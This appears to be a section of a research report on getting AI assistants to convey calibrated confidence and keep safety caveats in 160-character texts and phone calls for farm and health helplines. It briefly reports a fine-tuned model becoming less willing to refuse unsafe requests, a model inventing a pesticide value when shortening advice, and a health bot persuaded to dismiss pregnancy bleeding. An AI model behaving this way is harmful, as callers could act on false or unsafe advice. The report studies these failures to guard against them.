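Before a ministry can compare wordings in a trial, it needs an assistant that can estimate how likely it is to be right, express that in a few characters and keep the safety rules in its answers. Researchers have developed most of the training methods on English trivia and exam questions and have not tested them on text messages or calls. Templates and automatic checks are closer to being ready for use, and one research team has measured how well they work in 160-character messages.

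### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1, to give a confidence figure with each answer. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model each training question several times and count how many of the answers agree.
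2. Use questions with known answers to find out how often the model is right at each level of agreement. If answers that agree nine times in ten are right only 60% of the time, the target is 60%.
3. Train the model to give its most common answer together with the target figure.

After training, the model has to answer each question only once, so callers don't wait while it compares 20 drafts.

Before training, both models' confidence figures clustered around 85% to 95%. After training, GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error on new questions of the kinds it had trained on fell from 41–75 points to 4–8 points, but its answers were no more accurate.

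The benefits were smaller on subjects the training didn't cover. The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error in percentage points and how often a right answer got a higher confidence figure than a wrong one.

| | Before | Trained to state confidence | Also trained to compare questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: calibration error | 23 | 18 | 15 |
| Medicine: right above wrong | 71% | 75% | 79% |
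| Law: calibration error | 33 | 20 | 15 |
| Law: right above wrong | 58% | 63% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions: calibration error | 10 | 18 | 13 |
| Common misconceptions: right above wrong | 67% | 73% | 76% |

In the comparison exercise, the model saw two questions and picked the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on one exercise did not improve performance on the other. Training on both helped GPT-4.1 mini with both, but made Llama 3.1 worse at comparing. Calibration also got worse on questions about common misconceptions, which is a concern for a helpline whose callers often start from a wrong idea.

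The second step needs people to mark answers. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped this step and trained GPT-4.1 mini on its raw rate of agreement, errors on the familiar kinds of question stayed between 23 and 40 points. A farm line would therefore need an agronomist to mark a set of answers before training.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Their reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

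reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70%, but 0.40 if it always states 100%. If its accuracy rises and its stated confidence rises to match, its average reward rises too, so the reward doesn't encourage it merely to state lower confidence. Calibration improved on both familiar and unfamiliar question sets.

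Marking answers in Hausa or Telugu will probably take longer than training the assistant. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training with a similar method on 18,000 questions took 10 to 14 hours on a single processor, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Training on farm advice can also have side effects. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) reports an exploratory test in which fine-tuning a model on Bengali farm advice made it less likely to refuse unsafe requests. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained models for Digital Green, the nonprofit behind FarmerChat, to favour precise values over hedged ranges. That is right for a dose of urea, but if the models also stop hedging diagnoses, they will report a 70% chance of armyworm as a definite case.

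### Rewarding a text for what its reader learns

An accurate confidence figure can still mislead the person who receives it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore rewarded a model for how well a reader could forecast the right answer after reading its text.

They first had the model write many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model summarised these, giving each claim a confidence that matched how often it appeared, and the first model learned to write in the same way. Then came reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, a reader used it to give each possible answer to a related question a probability, and the model earned

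reward = log f(x, z)ᵧ

where x is the question, z is the text, y is the right answer and f(x, z)ᵧ is the probability the reader gave to that answer. The reward is highest, on average, when the reader's probabilities match how often each answer is right.

Using people as readers would have been too slow, so Band and colleagues trained software to imitate a language model's reading. This added two penalties to the formula:

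reward = log f(x, z)ᵧ − λ × |1 − sum of the reader's probabilities| − β × log(π(z) ÷ π₀(z))

The first penalty makes the software reader's probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the model from drifting into odd phrases that happen to get good results from the software reader. It compares π(z), the chance that the model now writes this text, with π₀(z), the chance that it would have done so before reinforcement learning. λ and β set the strength of each penalty.

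The method made Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, much better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. Tests with human readers showed this on trivia questions, and tests with simulated readers showed it on biomedical questions and on biographies, which the training hadn't included.

The texts were paragraphs, with phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that", which takes up 35 characters, or half of a 70-character message. Band and colleagues set no such limit, but it is easy to add by letting the reader see only the first 160 characters:

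reward = log f(x, z₁₆₀)ᵧ − the same penalties

Text after the first 160 characters adds nothing to the score, so the model has to put what the reader needs before that point. For messages in Devanagari, the limit would be 70 characters.

The reward can cover safety caveats by including questions about them. The table shows scores for two of the 70-character armyworm texts on three questions, without the penalties. One text gives the chances ("Armyworm 70% likely. Rain 60% likely in 6 hours, washes off spray"), and the other gives instructions ("Armyworm. Spray on a dry morning. Gloves, mask. No harvest for 14 days"). The readers' probabilities are invented, and the rewards use natural logarithms.

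| Question | Reader of the chances | Average reward | Reader of the instructions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it armyworm? (yes in 70% of cases) | 70% yes | −0.6 | 95% yes | −0.9 |
| Will it rain within six hours? (yes in 60%) | 60% yes | −0.7 | 50% yes | −0.7 |
| How many days between spraying and harvest? (14) | 10% on 14 | −2.3 | 95% on 14 | −0.1 |
| Total | | −3.6 | | −1.7 |

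Including the instructions scores higher than including the chances because hardly anyone could guess the fourteen days. With only the first two questions, the chances would score higher. So the people who write the training questions decide which caveats the model keeps, and if no question covers the harvest, the model learns to leave it out. These writers can also weight the questions differently, but here the pest question would need about seven times the weight of the harvest question for the chances to score higher.

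The choice of software reader matters just as much, because one that takes "30%" literally will give high scores to texts that many farmers misread. A service could train its software reader on what real callers understood from earlier messages, although that remains a proposal.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes one of two later methods that change the wording of an answer after the model has produced it. The method uses a list of hedges, each rated for how much confidence people are likely to hear in it, and rewrites the answer with hedges that match a target confidence level. Language models supplied the ratings, so a phone service would have to collect its own from callers.

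*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes a doubtful answer less specific instead of adding a hedge. This could work well in a text message. If the assistant is unsure whether a pest is armyworm or stem borer, it can write "A caterpillar is eating your maize." Both are caterpillars, so the message is true either way and needs no percentage. But the message doesn't help if the two pests need different treatment.

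### Writing to the limit

An assistant that writes a full answer and then shortens it can lose a caveat at either step. It could instead write the short message directly from a list of facts that experts have checked. Singh and colleagues built such a list for Bihar by breaking 11,966 expert answers into about 110,000 single facts, each with the dose, timing or method a farmer needs. A second model then combines the relevant facts into a friendly reply and adds safety precautions, which raised the safety score from 3.4 to as much as 4.1 out of 5.

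The average answer contains nine facts, and one fact about urea takes 79 characters. Two facts of that length would fill a text message, leaving no room for the second model to add precautions.

Models also can't be relied on to count characters. *Better with Experience* (2026) had models write health notes for social media with a limit of 280 characters. GPT-4.1 kept to the limit 41% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 65% of the time, and Grok 4.3 99% of the time. Ordinary software can count characters exactly and send a draft back to the model if it's too long, but it should never cut off the end.

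Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026), in *KrishokTech*, compared different ways of shortening pesticide advice. They cut 100 long Bengali answers to 160 characters and checked whether the dose and the name of the chemical were still there.

| Method | Dose kept | Chemical kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple truncation | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| A language model shortens the answer | 89 | 56 | 51 |
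| Software copies the doses by fixed rules | 92 | 34 | 32 |
| Software copies the doses and the nearest chemical name | 94 | 63 | 61 |

Reza and colleagues consider 61 too low for the text to replace the full answer. But the scoring software recognised a chemical in only 67 of the 100 answers, so the best method kept both in about nine out of ten cases where it could have. The language model also made up one value and exceeded the limit twice. This was not a field test, and the scores don't cover gloves or waiting periods. Messages of this length in Bengali script need two or three joined texts.

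#### Templates with slots

A template goes further than copying, because people write the fixed words in advance. The assistant fills in only the slots:

> [Pest] [confidence]% likely. [Sign to look for]? [Action, protection]. [Waiting period]. None? Don't spray. Rain by [time]: [chance]%.

For a question that arrives at 8 a.m., the armyworm message would then read:

> Armyworm 70% likely. Spray only if leaf funnel has caterpillars, on a dry morning, in gloves and mask. Don't harvest for 14 days after. Rain 60% likely by 2 pm.

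This takes 158 characters and keeps both percentages, the check and the fourteen days. A good translator can put the fixed words into Telugu once, so the software doesn't have to translate "if" or "don't" for every caller. On a voice line, a person can record the fixed words. The software copies the chance of rain from the weather service and the waiting period from the product label, so the language model can't change either.

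The two percentages need separate slots because they come from different sources and call for different responses. A slot also needs an option for "we don't know". Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, compares a coin that a statistician has tossed a hundred times with a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Both forecasts are 50:50, but only the first rests on evidence. If the weather service has no usable forecast for a district, "We can't forecast rain today" is safer than "No rain forecast today", which a farmer will read as a promise of dry weather.

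In Hindi, a new pest name can make a template's fixed words ungrammatical, because verbs and adjectives change with the gender of the noun. Templates also can't answer questions that nobody foresaw, and answering those was the reason for using a language model. The model can still choose a template, or pass the question on when none fits.

The Indian maternal chatbot already uses fixed text for danger signs, where a mistake could do the most harm.

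#### Caveats that the software may not drop

*SemanticZip* (2026) proposes sorting the details in a text before shortening it, so that ordinary ones can be cut while safety-critical ones, such as a severe allergy, stay word for word. The experiment had only five invented cases, so it shows little about how well this works.

For a helpline, experts would write a ranked list of caveats for each kind of advice. They could reasonably rank each caveat by multiplying the harm from ignoring it by the chance that the person doesn't already know it. Most farmers know that rain washes spray off, but many will never have heard of a waiting period before harvest, so the fourteen-day wait should rank above the advice to spray on a dry morning, even though both appear in the full answer.

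The list also needs a rule for when the protected items don't fit in one text. The best 70-character armyworm text included the caterpillars, the gloves and the fourteen days, but had no room for the dry morning. If experts put all four on the protected list, the software has to send a second text. This doubles the cost of the message, so the service has a reason to keep the list short.

#### A second look

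A separate program can then compare the finished message with the list and the source. In KrishokTech, software checks every dose against the official farm guidance and deletes any sentence whose dose it can't confirm. It caught 114 of 118 errors that Reza and colleagues had inserted, and rejected none of 38 correct answers. If 5% of drafts contained a wrong dose, about one message in 590 would still go out with a wrong dose. Real errors may be harder to spot than inserted ones. Deleting a sentence can also remove a caveat, so the check for caveats should come last.

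A fixed rule can look up a dose, but a language model is needed to detect a lost condition, as when "if you find them, spray" becomes "check, then spray". *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a design for farm advice in Ghana, adds a model that critiques each draft. On 1,240 simulated pest reports, this raised the share of answers that followed official policy from 83% to 89%. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a separate set of 135 reports.

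### A round trip for three messages

The next step is to test the message in the form people receive. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes the process that five farm assistants in Kenya and Bihar broadly follow. Software transcribes the caller's question and translates it into English, a model answers, and more software translates the answer back and reads it aloud. A Kenyan caller hears the reply five to eight seconds after asking.

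A round-trip test would continue the chain until the answer was back in English text:

1. Experts write a full answer and mark its chances and caveats.
2. The assistant shortens it.
3. Software translates the short message and reads it aloud over a real phone connection.
4. Other software transcribes the recording and translates it back.
5. A checker counts the caveats that are left, and people who heard the recording report the chances they understood.

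This test is a proposal, but all its parts already exist. The checker should score the text after each step so the team can see where a caveat disappeared. Converting the message back can also add errors that callers would not have heard, or hide errors that they would. If software translates "may" as "can" and then back as "may", the final text looks correct, so a speaker of the language should listen to a sample.

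The table compares three versions of the armyworm message: the shortened one that begins "Likely fall armyworm", the conditional one that begins "Open leaf funnel", and the template version above. The full answer has five caveats: spray only if you find the caterpillar, wait for a dry morning, wear gloves and a mask, wear boots and long sleeves, and don't harvest for 14 days after spraying. The table's first row comes from the messages, and the other figures are invented to show how the scoring works.

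| | Shortened | Conditional | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats in the text, out of 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Caveats the average listener can repeat | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Listeners who know the 14 days start at spraying | 35% | 80% | 65% |
| Average gap for the pest (70% sent) | 18 points | – | 9 points |
| Average gap for rain (60% sent) | 24 points | – | 12 points |

The shortened message scores only 2 because it turned the condition into a task and left out when the fourteen days begin. All three versions leave out the boots and sleeves.

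The gap has to be measured for each listener and then averaged. If one listener thinks the chance of armyworm is 40% and another thinks it is 100%, their average is the right answer, 70%, but each of them is off by 30 points. The conditional version doesn't give a chance, so there is no gap to measure. Leaving out the chance does no harm for the pest, since the farmer looks in the funnel anyway, but a farmer planning her day may want to know the chance of rain.

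Adding these rows into one score could let a small gap for rain offset a large gap for residue on food. It is safer to reject any message that leaves too many people unaware of a protected caveat, and to compare the gaps only among the remaining messages. If the service required 75% of listeners to know when the fourteen days begin, only the conditional version would pass. The template version contains as many caveats, but its two percentages give people more to remember.

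The test set should also include frightened callers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which models explained probabilities less often when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Several benchmarks now cover part of what a helpline needs.

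OpenAI's HealthBench includes a group of conversations about hedging. In an example in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), someone demands a definite cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. The assistant being tested declines to diagnose it and lists possible causes. Scorers award points against a list of criteria and divide the total by the maximum, so an answer that misses one danger sign can still score well by meeting the other criteria.

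Another group of 482 conversations concerns emergencies. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that doctors agreed on a category for 453 of them, and put 180 of those in the category where the need for emergency care depends on something the person hasn't mentioned. A good answer either explains which signs would make it an emergency or asks for the missing fact. These 180 conversations come close to testing whether an assistant includes a caveat like "if the child cannot drink, go to the clinic today" when it should, but the benchmark doesn't require the answer to fit in a text message.

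*Before You Continue* (2026) is the closest match to the fourteen-day wait. It uses conversations built from 320 invented situations to test whether 13 models detect risks that depend on time, such as the gap between doses of a medicine or how long food has been left out.

Farm benchmarks concentrate on facts. The benchmark by Singh and colleagues measures how many of the experts' facts an answer includes, how many of the answer's own facts are right, and whether any contradict the experts. The first measure is seriously flawed for short messages because a text with room for three of nine facts scores 33% whether it keeps the fourteen days or a tip about manure. Giving protected caveats more weight would fix this.

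KrishokChat has 20,112 items that test whether a model refuses an unsafe request or asks for a missing detail such as the crop. It also includes 1,000 questions from real farmers, who write briefly and leave out details. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) uses experts to rate answers from 1 to 5 on whether they state that the evidence is insufficient or that someone needs to inspect the plant.

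For voice, *VoxSafeBench* (2026) presents the same requests as text, clean speech, and speech with different speakers and background noise. It covers safety, fairness and privacy, but its comparison of existing audio benchmarks has no column for hedges or caveats.

A benchmark for text messages and calls could combine the conditional emergencies from HealthBench, the farmers' questions from KrishokChat and the noisy speech from VoxSafeBench. It could limit each answer to 70 or 160 characters by text, or to 30 seconds by voice.

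### Can a model play the farmer?

Interviewing callers is slow, so developers increasingly have a language model play the user. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared such simulated users with 50 real people. In an earlier experiment, those people had read only the opening of an AI's answer and then decided whether to rely on it.

The real people relied on answers with doubtful openings about 9% of the time. A simulated user running on Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft model, did so 77% of the time, and one running on the smallest Qwen model never relied on any answer, however confident. Even the best simulated user differed from the real people by 22.5 percentage points on average. Predicting the overall human average in every case would have given an error of 27.2 points, so the simulation was barely better than ignoring the wording.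 These were all open models from 2024, and a stronger model might come closer.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with real participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer service tasks for an online shop. On tasks where the shop's assistant always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of the Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with the Americans. Replacing only the model that played the customer changed the assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

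The mismatch also depended on who the real users were. Among people aged 18 to 34, it averaged 13 points for Americans who spoke standard American English, 16 for Kenyans, 18 for Nigerians and 19 for Indians. All of them were proficient in English and typed on a screen, so the mismatch could well be larger for a farmer who phones in Telugu. Simulated users also asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. If a simulated mother asks "Is there anything else I should watch for?", the assistant will list danger signs that a real caller who didn't ask would never hear.

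Simulated users are good for finding an assistant's faults, but they can't be trusted to estimate how many people will understand a message. When a simulated user persuaded a health bot that bleeding in pregnancy was nothing to worry about, the test revealed a weakness in the bot, regardless of how many real women argue that way.

### Asking people to say it back

Asking people whether they understood a message doesn't work well either. Collis and colleagues surveyed more than 800 farmers and found high satisfaction with the five assistants, yet a third said the information was not easy to understand. Farmers with less schooling said this more often, and the sample was better educated than most small-scale farmers.

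*Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) describes feedback on a British website that estimates the chance of having a baby through IVF. Of 37 patients, 24% said they did not understand their results. The real share may be higher, because someone who misreads a percentage usually doesn't know it. Sivaprasad and Reiter plan to give people comprehension tasks instead of asking for ratings.

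By phone, this can take the form of teach-back, a method from nursing in which patients explain their instructions in their own words. An interviewer calls a day or two after the message and asks questions that require using it:

- "If you spray on the 3rd, when can you first pick the maize?" The answer is the 17th. Someone who only remembers "fourteen days" may still get this wrong, as many patients did with "twice daily".
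- "What would you do if there were no caterpillars?"
- "Think of ten mornings with this forecast. On how many would it rain?"

The interviewer then corrects any mistakes, because a farmer who misunderstood the message might spray without gloves. Farmers also learn from these corrections, so researchers who want to know what farmers did after the message alone need to ask a separate group.

Suppose a randomised test compares two wordings. Half of the people understand the old one, and the team wants to detect a rise to 55%. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each version needs

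(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560 people

or about 1,600 to be safe, as with the monsoon texts. If only 55% of people pick up, as in the Odisha trial, interviewers have to call about 2,840 per version. A rise from 50% to 60% is much easier to detect and needs only about 385 completed interviews per version. Small teams should therefore begin with wordings that differ a lot, such as a percentage against an instruction, and leave the choice between "60%" and "6 in 10" until later.

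Neighbours may show each other their messages, in which case the team has to give everyone in a village the same version. As with the blocks in Odisha, each extra interview in the same place then adds less information. The sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of people interviewed per village and r measures how alike they are. With 20 people per village and an r of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which means about 3,040 people in 152 villages for each version. With five people per village, it is 1.2, which means about 1,870 people in 374 villages. For phone interviews the second plan is usually cheaper, because nobody has to travel to the extra villages.

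A service needs to keep checking after it settles on a wording, because a new version of the model may hedge differently. Fifty teach-back calls a week are too few to reveal small changes. If 80% of people normally understand the harvest rule, the weekly figure can vary by about 11 points either way by chance. But fifty calls a week are enough for the service to notice within days if an update has made the assistant stop mentioning the rule.
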